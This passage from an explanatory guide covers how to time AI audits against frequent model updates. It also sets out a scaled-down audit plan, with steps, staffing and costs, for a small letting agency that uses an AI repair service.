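A slow audit may describe a version of the system that is no longer in use. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of reviews to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance in depth once or twice a year, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for behaviour that can change daily. For the repair service, that could mean an annual visit to the dispatchers' office,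 a new set of test messages after every model update, and a daily count of unfinished reports.

### A reduced version for small organisations

One respondent to Owotogbe and colleagues' survey warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". Suppose a letting agency with 12 staff and 300 homes buys the same repair service. It can't spend £24,000 on an audit, but it can follow the same steps on a smaller scale.

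| Step | Who takes part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question, map the service, list failures and match them to people | Lead auditor, office manager, booking clerk, two tenants | Half a day |
| Agree access and confidentiality | Lead auditor, office manager | During the same half-day |
| Gather evidence separately | Lead auditor checks past repairs; security specialist checks accounts; tenants send invented messages | Two days, one day and two hours |
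| Interpret the evidence and settle severity | Lead auditor, security specialist, tenants | Half a day |
| Write the report | Lead auditor | One day |
| Retest after three months | Lead auditor, security specialist, tenants | Half a day |

The lead auditor works four and a half days and the security specialist two, so at £600 a day their fees come to £3,900. The agency should pay the tenants as well. The agency saves money mainly by having the lead auditor read the vendor's test results instead of testing the model thoroughly, and the report says that nobody on the team checked those results independently.

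Several agencies that use the same vendor could share the cost of a proper model test. Each would still need to examine its own office, because one booking clerk may read every message while another looks only at the labels. They should also keep their results separate, since a problem at one agency can be missed in combined figures.

An agency that can't afford an outside lead auditor could exchange managers with another agency for a week. Each manager would know how repairs work and have no part in the service under review, though managers who review each other's services may be tempted to trade lenient findings. If an exchange isn't possible, one employee from outside the repairs team can review the service from each of IQT's four perspectives on a different day. That employee should still ask a tenant to try the form.
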